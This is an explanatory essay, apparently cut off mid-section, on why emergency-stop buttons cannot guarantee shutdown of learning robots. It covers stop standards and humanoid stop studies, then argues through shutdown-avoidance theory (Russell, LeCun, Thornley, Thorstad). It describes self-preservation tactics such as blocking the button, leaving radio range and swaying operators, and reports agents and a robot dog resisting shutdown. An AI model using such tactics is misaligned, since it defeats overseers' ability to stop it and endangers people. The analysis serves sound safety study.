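# Why a physical stop button cannot settle shutdown for a robot that anticipates it

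## What does a robot's stop button guarantee?

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine when there is danger. On an industrial robot it is usually a large red button that latches when pushed, and a factory cell often has several. The device has become a subject in AI safety because a robot that learns may change its behaviour in anticipation of being stopped. If it acts before anyone touches the button, the quality of the wiring behind the button may matter little. On one view, the button is reliable only if the robot is indifferent to it, meaning that the robot expects to do equally well, by its own measure, whether or not someone presses it.

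### From the button to the brakes

Most manufacturers follow rules written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, that the function work at all times, and that it override the machine's other operations. The stop must hold until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The standard also calls for a design that lets a person decide to press the button without having to weigh the consequences.

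A robot's stop button works through a circuit separate from the control software. Pressing the button forces electrical contacts open and breaks the circuit, so a cut cable has the same effect. A safety controller detects the break and opens two contactors, which are heavy switches on the power line to the motors. If one contactor sticks, the other still cuts the power. The safety controller is separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements, so faulty motion software cannot keep the contactors closed. On a typical arm, cutting the power also engages spring-loaded brakes, which only electricity holds open.

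Engineers can estimate how often such a circuit will fail dangerously. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in 15,500 years of continuous operation. The two contactors account for about a fifth of that rate.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of halting:

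- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* notes that people often confuse these categories with the emergency stop. A category describes only how the motion ends, whatever started the stop. According to ABB's manual, for example, the installer of an IRB 14000 robot can choose category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop.

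Cutting power can cause harm, even on a machine bolted to the floor. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism and may have to stay on during a stop. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) makes the more general point that halting a physical action midway can create new risks. The designer of a fixed machine can usually list these cases in advance and provide for them.

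### Stops that nobody has to press

Safety engineers do not rely heavily on the stop button. ISO 13850 classes it as a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, advises against using complementary measures as the main protection when the initial risk is medium or higher. A button does not keep people away from the hazard, and a person may already be in the robot's path by the time someone reaches for it.

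A protective stop fills part of that gap because a sensor triggers it. The sensor may be a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening), a pressure mat or a scanner, and it connects to a safety input on the robot's controller. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

Some newer robots do the sensing on board. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that monitors its surroundings for people and then moves aside, stands still or sits down. The "fear" in the headline refers to this safety routine. How far such a routine can be relied on depends on evidence about its failures. Ding and colleagues fitted their own humanoid with an onboard obstacle stop based on laser ranging, but left it out of their safety argument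 because they had not established that it was reliable or independent.

A loss-of-signal stop halts the robot unless it keeps receiving a permission signal. The simplest version is the enabling device, a switch that a technician holds while working near a robot arm. OSHA describes a three-position type that lets the robot move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, since a startled person might do either.

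The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies the same principle to remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a function that lets a person supervise it from a distance, and it must not be able to operate while that function is inactive.

Ding and colleagues tested a loss-of-signal stop on a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. They broke the link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a cable or halting the safety controller, and ran three trials of each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials cannot establish a failure rate, but they show the mechanism working on a robot with legs. As a side effect of the design, any controller that scores better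 by continuing to run also scores better by preserving the permission signal.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Most of this equipment is designed on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. That assumption fails for walking robots. A biped stays upright only because a controller keeps correcting its balance, so it falls if it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering society IEEE, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that a collapsing one could trap a toddler or a pet underneath.

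The humanoid in the Siemens researchers' test cell has no contactors to cut power to its motors. Pressing its emergency stop sends a wireless message from the safety controller to a program on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, which commands the robot's walking policy to come to a standstill and hold it. Established methods can put a failure rate on everything up to the radio link, but nobody has a failure rate for the software on the robot that replaces the contactors. The researchers compare the result only tentatively to a category 1 stop, in which a machine stops under control and then loses power, because they have not verified whether or when the robot's power goes off.

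The reliability of such a stop depends on where the fault is. If the software that chooses tasks goes wrong and sends the robot towards a person, the walking policy still works, so it can receive the stop command and halt the robot. But if the fault is in the walking policy or the computer it runs on, the stop depends on the part that is failing. Cutting the power to a fixed arm works in both cases.

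Stopping time is also less certain. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step has to place its foot first. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the body alone and put the worst case for the whole stopping chain at about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the relevant standard assumes, covers nearly 1.8 metres. Too abrupt a halt can topple the robot, so braking harder is not an easy remedy.

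In some states, a humanoid robot cannot stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They define the stoppability of a state as the probability that a fixed fallback controller, switched on in that state, brings the robot to a stable stance within a time limit without a fall or a forbidden collision. Their monitor uses a neural network trained on simulated stops to estimate this probability while the robot works. When the estimate drops below a threshold, the monitor triggers the stop itself, before a safe stop becomes impossible.

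The best figures on how often a humanoid robot stops safely come from Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. They trained a stop controller for a simulated G1 and tested it from 179,650 starting states drawn from recordings of human movement. The robot reached a safe standstill from 96.4 percent of them. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

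A harsher test triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment in each of 59 movement clips, which included dancing and fighting. In the five clips with the highest danger scores, the stop failed in 45 of 50 trials. The system allows for this by switching the joints to damping unless two separate estimates both indicate that an upright stop is feasible. Damped joints only resist motion, so the robot goes down. The stop controller also works by sending speed targets to an existing walking network, so this stop too depends on learned walking.

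This makes the effect of pressing the button depend on what the robot is doing at that instant, which ISO 13850 was meant to rule out. The problem is starker for flying robots. A multirotor drone that loses power falls, so a safe stop usually means hovering or landing under control, and both need a working flight controller.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance on the ground, which it describes as having "actively controlled stability". ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so it faces further rounds of review before publication. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. That timeline suggests publication in mid-2028. The draft excludes airborne robots, such as drones, and robots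 outside industrial workplaces, such as humanoids in homes.

Prather and Keller see a deeper problem in the lack of an agreed test for balance as a safety function. They also doubt that failures per hour is the right measure, because a humanoid can fall even when every component is working. A success rate for the stop as a whole would be a better measure.

### The chance of a stop in time

A press leads to a safe halt only if several things go right in order. Someone has to decide to press. That person has to deliver the press, by reaching the button or getting the command through while it can still help. Then the body has to halt. If each chance is conditional on the step before it having succeeded, the chances multiply:

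P(stop in time) = P(decide) × P(deliver, given the decision) × P(halt, given delivery)

The table works this through with invented values for the two human steps.

| Case | Decide | Deliver | Halt | Stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm, normal conditions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.999999 | 0.931 |
| Fixed arm, delivery hindered | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.475 |
| Humanoid, average over simulated states | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.964 | 0.897 |
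| Humanoid, hardest clips at their worst moments | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.093 |

The value of 0.999999 for the fixed arm is also illustrative, but its size is realistic. The Siemens figure is a failure rate per hour, so the chance that a press fails also depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed, which is on average half the time between checks. At 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, checking the circuit about every eleven days leaves about one chance in a million that it has failed when someone presses the button. With one check a year, the chance that a press stops the arm would still be about 0.99997.

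In the second row, the robot's behaviour has lowered the chance of delivery to 0.5, for example because the robot is standing between the operator and the button. The chance of a stop in time falls by almost half, even though every component of the circuit is as reliable as before. Better components could not make up for this loss, because raising 0.999999 to 1 improves the result by about one part in a million, and the product can never exceed its smallest factor.

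The halting values in the humanoid rows come from Long and colleagues. The starting states came from human movement, and the researchers deliberately sought out the worst moments, so the values are not estimates for a robot at work. A failed stop in these rows generally means a fall, which also ends the motion, but dangerously. The rows do show that a legged robot's body can be the weakest part of the chain.

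A protective stop uses a sensor to trigger the halt, so no person has to decide to stop the robot and reach for the button. A loss-of-signal stop halts the robot when its communication link breaks, a failure that would otherwise block the stop command. Neither makes the robot more likely to come to rest safely once the command has arrived.

### Learned control and two senses of anticipation

Failure rates like the Siemens figure describe worn contacts and faulty electronics. These faults are no more likely when someone is about to press the button. On an arm that repeats a programmed path, the operator's intention to press the button also doesn't make it harder to reach. A robot that has learned its behaviour may be different, and describing it requires a few machine learning terms.

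A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. The stop policy of Long and colleagues takes in 93 numbers, among them the direction of gravity, the joint angles and the previous action, and it runs fifty times a second. An episode is one training run. Theirs last ten seconds, or end early when the robot has stopped safely or fallen. The reward is a number that the training program assigns at each step to score what has just happened, and the return is the total over the run, often with later reward counted for less:

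G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Researchers can also use a return to make predictions. Long and colleagues do this for one of their two estimates, scoring a successful stop as 1 and everything else as 0, with γ at 0.999999. The expected return from any state is then almost exactly the probability that a stop begun there will succeed.

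There are three main kinds of learned robot control. The first is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error process just described. The training usually happens in simulation, and these policies are common in walking robots. The second is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It learns largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, so its training may involve no reward for finishing a task. The third uses a general language model, which receives a description of the scene and issues commands such as "go to the shelf" for other software to carry out. One robot can combine them, with a language model picking the task and a reinforcement-learning policy moving the legs.

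Anticipation here means behaviour that depends on the prospect of being stopped. It can be explicit, as when the robot predicts that someone is about to press the button and chooses its action based on that prediction. A clear example would be a language model that writes "the operator is walking towards the button" before it picks the next command.

Anticipation can also be a habit learned in training. Suppose people interrupted episodes less often when the robot happened to stay far from the button, and those episodes earned a higher return. Training would then reinforce staying away, and the trained policy would keep the robot away from the button without representing a button press.

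In familiar surroundings, a robot that avoids its stop button out of habit can behave the same way as one that predicts presses. If someone moves the button to another wall, the first robot keeps avoiding the old spot, whereas the second can adjust as soon as it detects the new one. The robot monitors of Sun and colleagues and Long and colleagues already compute explicit predictions about stops, but they estimate whether a stop would succeed, not whether anyone is about to press the button.

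## Why would a robot that expects to be stopped try to prevent it?

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI that follows its own motivations and a person with a finger on a detonator. The person will blow up the AI at the slightest sign that it has turned against people. Armstrong pointed out that the AI could still misbehave if it first seized the explosives or the detonators, or gained control of the person. He thought the explosives would make misbehaving only slightly harder for a vastly intelligent AI.

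Each of the three targets affects one factor in the chance that the robot is stopped in time. Taking control of the human makes it less likely that anyone decides to press the button, taking control of the detonators makes the press less likely to get through, and taking control of the explosives makes it less likely to work. A good stop circuit secures only the last factor, that a press works once it gets through.

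*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes a similar distinction in a formal model of shutdown, where the AI makes two decisions. The first comes before the human chooses whether to shut it down, and can influence that choice. The second is whether to obey. A button that cuts power to the motors takes only the second decision away from the robot, so the robot can still influence whether the human presses it. Tests of AI systems can also miss the first decision. *ShutdownMod* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents, measures whether an agent complies once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get full marks.

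### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting avoidance rests on these premises:

1. The button halts the robot only if someone presses it and the press gets through in time.
2. The robot's earlier behaviour affects how likely that is.
3. The robot anticipates the press, either by predicting it or through a habit left by training.
4. By its own measure, the robot does worse if someone stops it.
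5. The robot takes whichever available action does best by that measure.

If all five premises hold and the robot has an easy enough way to make a stop less likely, the robot will use it unless something in its motivation cancels the gain. That gain is the avoidance incentive. Indifference cancels it by making premise 4 false. A strong enough aversion to interfering with the button would also cancel it, and deference might too. A deferential robot takes a person's wish to stop it as evidence that stopping is better.

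Nobody seriously disputes premise 1. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the robot's body and surroundings. It is false, for example, for a bolted-down arm that repeats one programmed path. Most of the theoretical dispute is about premises 4 and 5, because they are claims about what a learning system ends up pursuing and how consistently it pursues it.

The argument requires the robot to have only one motive for resisting, which is to finish its task. It does not assume fear or a wish to live. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes an early version by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions "will resist being turned off" because of the nature of goal-driven systems. If the robot loses power, it loses the game. Some systems may also protect themselves for their own sake. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found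 that some cited the unfinished task when they resisted and others cited their own fate.

### A delivery robot's arithmetic

Suppose a robot carries supplies around a hospital and scores one point per delivery. It expects to make 20 more, so carrying on is worth V = 20. On its usual route past the staff, the chance that someone stops it before it makes any of them is p = 0.10, and it then scores nothing. It could instead take a service corridor where it meets almost nobody. This detour loses the robot the equivalent of half a delivery (c = 0.5) but cuts the chance of a stop to q = 0.02.

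The expected scores are:

Usual route: (1 − p)V = 0.90 × 20 = 18

Service corridor: (1 − q)(V − c) = 0.98 × 19.5 = 19.11

The corridor wins by 1.11 deliveries. In general, avoidance pays when

(p − q)V > (1 − q)c

The left side is the value the detour saves by preventing stops. The right side is the value lost by taking the detour, multiplied by the chance that the robot is still running to bear that loss. With these numbers, the detour is worth taking when V is above 6.125.

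| Deliveries ahead (V) | Usual route | Service corridor | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 | Usual route |
| 6 | 5.40 | 5.39 | Usual route |
| 7 | 6.30 | 6.37 | Service corridor |
| 20 | 18.00 | 19.11 | Service corridor |
| 100 | 90.00 | 97.51 | Service corridor |

A robot does not take the corridor if it looks only one delivery ahead or discounts the future steeply. If each delivery counts for 80 percent of the one before it, the 20 deliveries together are worth only about 4.9 times the first, and the robot stays among the staff. At 90 percent they are worth about 8.8 times the first, and it takes the corridor. Short-sightedness therefore keeps the button within the staff's reach, but a robot that cannot plan beyond its next few deliveries is also less useful.

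This calculation does not include the reason for the stop. A nurse might press the button because the robot is about to run over a patient's foot, or might press it by mistake. The robot counts only deliveries, so it treats either stop as a loss of 20 deliveries.

The example also gives a rough idea of how close to indifference a robot must be. Let S be the score the robot expects if someone stops it, which so far has been zero. Avoidance then raises the robot's expected score when (p − q)(V − S) > (1 − q)c. If S equals V, the left side is zero, so no detour that lowers the score is worthwhile. But this particular detour stops being worthwhile once S rises above 13.9, well short of 20, because it lowers the score by a fairly large amount. If the detour lost the robot only a tenth of a delivery, S would have to be above 18.8.

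### Russell's coffee robot and LeCun's objections

The best-known public argument about these premises began in September 2019, when Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They wrote that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop a survival instinct that leads to a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the comments on LeCun's post about the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

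Russell described a simple decision problem in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best solution includes pressing that button, even though nobody has given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

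Russell was right about the problem he described, provided that pressing the button sets back the robot's objective less than the risk it removes. In the delivery example, this holds when c is zero, so any reduction in the chance of a stop is worth having. Russell established that a robot with an ordinary task and no drive for survival can still have reason to avoid being stopped. He did not show that anyone would build a robot with that objective, or that a real robot would have such an effective countermeasure available.

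LeCun's replies mostly concerned those two gaps. He first noted that the robot's interest in its own survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct, and the hospital robot likewise returns to its usual route when it has six deliveries left. But that doesn't help anyone who needs to stop the robot earlier, and many commercial robots have a queue of work that never runs out.

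His main reply was about motivation. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he wrote, to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, just as they would be to build cars without brakes. He thus accepts Russell's logic but denies premise 4 or 5 for any sensibly designed robot. How well this reply works depends on the safeguard. Suppose the hospital robot loses two points whenever it takes the service corridor to avoid staff. The penalty is enough with 20 deliveries ahead, when the detour gains only 1.11 points, but with more than about 31 ahead the gain exceeds the penalty. The penalty also covers only behaviour that the designers thought of and can detect.

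LeCun also said that designers could add new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared. But a robot that judges everything by its present objective can lose from a change to that objective, just as it loses from being stopped. If it expects the new terms to reduce its deliveries, premises 1 to 5 apply to the update as well. The proposal works if the robot cannot influence the update or has no reason to, but whether the robot has that property is the question at issue.

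He also argued that any machine is limited by physics and open to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would win if it had similar computing resources. The point about physics is a strong one for today's robots. People can lift a wheeled hospital robot or box it in, and if it has no effective way to avoid a stop, premise 2 fails. He offered little support for the claim that the specialist machine always wins. Even if it does, a person or another system still has to notice the problem and deploy it.

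Zador objected that switching off the human is unlikely to be the best plan, since other people might retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Zador's point arguably strengthens the case for concern. Violence is conspicuous and can provoke retaliation, so a robot that weighs the consequences will tend to prefer a quieter method, such as using a service corridor.

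The two sides also disagreed about how reliable designers are. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before. Russell took this as evidence for his own view, because a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of fixing such mistakes, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. By the end of the exchange, nobody had refuted Russell's decision problem or shown how often real objectives resemble it.

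More recently, Geoffrey Hinton made much the same argument, about agents that can create subgoals, when a reporter asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### Thornley's theorem

Russell's example covers one robot with one reward. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a more general result that does not require the agent to have a numerical score. He considers what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or after no press.

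The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options are on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
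- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
- It does not care about interfering with the button as such. Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere are equally good to it.

Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The last assumption and the one about equally ranked outcomes imply that the agent treats its three actions as differing only in the probability of a press. By the assumption about better chances, it then chooses the action that makes the outcome it prefers more likely.

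A robot that did better when stopped would also be a problem, because it might provoke people into pressing the button when they needed the robot to work.

An agent could escape both halves by having no preference about the press. Thornley's second theorem suggests that this will rarely happen by accident. He imagines an agent that can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a long run. Within each kind of run, it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of prospects, so that it ranks two as exactly equal whenever it has no preference between them, it can rank at most six of the 36 pairs as equal. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a preference about being shut down.

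The first theorem leaves out what the agent gives up by interfering, which was decisive for the hospital robot. Thornley's third theorem includes it. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now in order to discover 101 at the next step will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent will give up more. Likewise, with 20 deliveries ahead, the hospital robot would give up as many as 1.6 of them for the quieter corridor.

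These theorems replace premises 4 and 5 with weaker, more precise conditions, which shows where a designer could intervene. Most of the six assumptions look hard to give up in a useful robot. The assumption that the agent does not care about interfering seems the most natural to break, since a designer could train the robot to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley doubts that this training can provide real assurance. An agent trained not to block a person's way to the button may have learned to avoid only that tactic, and could still mislead the person or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. The theorem does not settle these doubts about what training can guarantee.

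### Other goals may outweigh staying on

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged both the informal argument and the theorems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that, without substantial further assumptions, they do not show that it would be hard to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. This question is narrower than whether a hospital robot would take a detour, and his case does not rest on denying that some systems resist shutdown in some situations.

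One objection is that an agent usually has more than one goal, and staying on may help with many of them but conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

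The objection concerns premise 4. Russell's coffee robot does worse when stopped because coffee is the only thing it values. A robot that also valued the staff's wishes might do better overall by staying where they can reach it. To predict whether a robot will avoid being stopped, we therefore need to know all of its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad is right that proponents of the argument often skip this step.

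It matters, though, which other goals the robot has. Concern for human welfare gives it a reason not to injure the nurse who is about to press the button, but little or no reason against taking a different corridor to avoid the nurse. Clark makes the general point that a goal of protecting human welfare rules out destroying the people it protects, but not making them less likely to use their power to intervene. The robot would need to value the staff's ability to stop it, or their wish to keep that ability, and designers cannot assume that a kind robot would value either.

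Thorstad's focus on catastrophe widens the gap between his case and the robot's. Few goals could still be achieved after an existential catastrophe, so an agent with a broad set of goals has strong reasons to let people prevent one. On an ordinary shift, the robot weighs a few late deliveries against a small chance of an accident. Its other goals then give it much weaker reasons to allow the stop, and a modest incentive to avoid it can outweigh them.

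### What a request to stop can change

Thorstad replies to Thornley that his theorem describes only the preferences an agent has before anyone has asked it for anything. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat the thing if no one had asked, but once its owner asks, it would rather drop it.

He therefore adds a step to Thornley's model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. People who urgently ask a machine to stop have probably seen something wrong, so the request should make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. If the agent also cares about respecting people's wishes, preventing a press after a request is worse than preventing one when nobody has asked. Such an agent does not fit Thornley's assumption that the agent does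 not care about interfering with the button in itself.

Both effects weaken premise 4, since an agent that has received the request may no longer do better by staying on. But they start only once the request is made, and an agent can act to avoid it before then. In Armstrong's scenario, the AI goes for the detonators before the person has seen any sign of trouble. The hospital robot turns into the service corridor before any nurse has spoken to it, so the request may never be made.

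Thorstad's point about evidence can be extended to cover this earlier stage. The hospital robot's future divides into three cases. In 90 percent, nobody stops it on either route. In 2 percent, someone stops it on both. In the other 8 percent, the detour prevents a stop that would have happened on the usual route. The detour gains the robot something only in that 8 percent, so what matters is the value of carrying on in those cases. Call it W. The detour then pays only if

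0.08W > 0.49

which means W must be above 6.125, the same threshold as before.

A robot that counts only deliveries sets W at 20, because the nurse's reasons do not affect its score. If its score also included harm to patients, and it expected nurses to press the button mostly when harm was likely, W could be far below 20, or negative. The robot would then stay on its usual route without being asked, because most of the stops it could avoid would probably prevent harm. The off-switch game, a formal model of a robot that is uncertain about what people want, builds on the same idea.

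This limits the argument, and it does not depend on indifference. It applies only if the robot's measure includes what the staff are trying to protect and the robot trusts their judgement enough to bring W below the threshold. Clark accepts a version of this limit, restricting his own argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in human intervention.

### What "most goals" can show

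Other theorists try to show, without assuming a particular goal, that agents typically avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They take a reward function and shuffle its values among the possible states of the world. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its long-run average reward. If the ten states have different rewards, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible arrangements. In the rest, the agent does best by staying on.

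The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to learned policies for later work. An obvious worry is that training does not produce goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to allow for this by considering only goals consistent with everything the agent did in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

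The argument also works by swapping rewards. Some goals fit the training and make shutdown the best choice in the new situation. In any such goal, the reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for another new state that the agent could return to repeatedly. The altered goal fits the training just as well, because neither state occurred in training. But shutdown is no longer the best choice, because the agent can collect the high reward again and again by staying on. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead to avoidance, or 90 percent when n is nine.

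Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this requires. The agent must learn a goal in training, and that goal must be drawn at random from all the goals that fit its training. Rewards cannot be negative, and the agent must discount the future only slightly. The new situation must also be one from which the agent cannot reach any state it visited in training. A hospital robot that meets an unfamiliar nurse in a familiar corridor does not satisfy this last condition.

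Thorstad's main criticism is that the random draw amounts to assuming that an agent learns nothing from training about situations it has not yet met. He compares this to a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. The chance that the person walks away is not simply one in four, because the person has learned from other cases that stealing and cruelty are wrong. He argues that modern AI systems also carry over what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour stop requests in many settings will probably honour them in a new one.

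Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around inside it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Yet an agent there is shut down for every practical purpose. Either the danger has an easy fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

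Both criticisms show that these theorems should not be used as forecasts. The proportion of possible goals that would lead a robot to avoid its button is not the probability that a particular trained robot will do so, unless there is some reason to think training picks goals in roughly that proportion. Thorstad does accept a more modest concern, that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. Designers can test for this gap in the training data and try to fill it.

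The criticisms do not undermine premise 4 when the robot's goal is known. The hospital robot counts deliveries, so it loses 20 when someone stops it, whatever other goals it might have had. Clark uses the same reasoning to answer the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who analysed agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found some bias towards keeping options open, but no reason to give better than even odds that such an agent would choose to promote its own survival. Clark replies that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown reduces how much of it the agent achieves, and that showing this doesn't require counting possible goals.

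That reply gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and Clark concedes that direction alone yields "an incentive, not a prediction". The hospital robot's incentive came to 1.11 deliveries only because it could take a corridor that cut its chance of being stopped from 10 percent to 2 percent, at a loss of half a delivery. Without that corridor, or another way to avoid the staff with little loss of deliveries, it would have continued past them.

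## What could a robot do, physically, before the button is pressed?

A robot can make a stop less likely before anyone touches the button. It could, for example, take a service corridor, stand in the way, drive out of radio range or ask the person not to press. These actions weaken different steps in the process, from the person's decision to the delivery of the stop signal to the robot's halt. A robot with nothing to gain from avoiding a stop could also do any of these things for innocent reasons.

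| Route | Step it weakens | What the robot needs | Innocent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, or putting objects, between people and the button | Deliver | To sense nearby objects, and to choose where it waits or sets things down | It parks in front of the button because the charger is there |
| Moving beyond reach or radio range | Deliver | To know its position or signal strength, and to choose its path | A delivery takes it into a basement with poor reception |
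| Keeping out of states that trip a sensor or alarm a supervisor | Decide, or the sensor that replaces the decision | Experience of what led to earlier stops, or a prediction of what will, and control of its speed and path | It slows down near people because that is safer |
| Influencing the person, by looking well behaved or by objecting | Decide | To detect that someone is watching or about to press, and a voice or expressive movement | It reports truthfully that it is halfway through a task |
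| Being where a stop is dangerous | Halt, and Decide if the person sees the danger | To sense its load and footing, and to choose when and where it carries things | It is on the stairs because the ward is upstairs |

A robot has more or fewer of these routes depending on its body and how much freedom its controller has. Even an arm bolted to the floor can set a box down where it blocks access to the button, if a learned policy controls the arm. Wheels or legs let a robot choose where it is when something goes wrong, and a loudspeaker lets it object to being stopped.

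The first three routes need little foresight, because the robot only needs a habit of waiting in one spot or keeping to one speed. A well-timed objection is harder, because the robot has to detect that someone is about to press the button. All five routes happen before the button is pressed, whereas in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent shutdown after seeing a person press the button.

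### Blocking the way, or leaving

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how a robot could learn to block its button. In one trial, it happens to block the way to the button, so nobody can interrupt it, and it earns more reward because the trial runs longer.

Riedl and Harrison point out that a robot could learn to lock a door or disable the operator by the same kind of accident. They also reject hiding the button from the robot's sensors, because the robot could infer from other observations that the button exists. Their scenario assumes a robot with capable enough sensors and effectors (the parts it acts with), and many working robots could not lock a door.

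Partly blocking the way to the button can be enough to delay shutdown. If a badly parked trolley adds four metres to the route of a nurse walking at 1.6 metres per second, the nurse reaches the button 2.5 seconds later. That delay is more than twice the worst-case time the Siemens researchers gave for their humanoid's whole stopping chain. A robot moving at one metre per second would cover another 2.5 metres in that time.

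A simpler option is for the robot to leave. If a wireless stop command has to reach the robot to work, it will fail once the robot is out of range. A loss-of-signal stop prevents this, because the robot halts when it leaves the covered area. Being out of a person's reach is not in itself evidence of avoidance, since drones normally work that way.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known example of a machine attacking the people who could stop it is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. In his account, the operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. After the trainers took points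 away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

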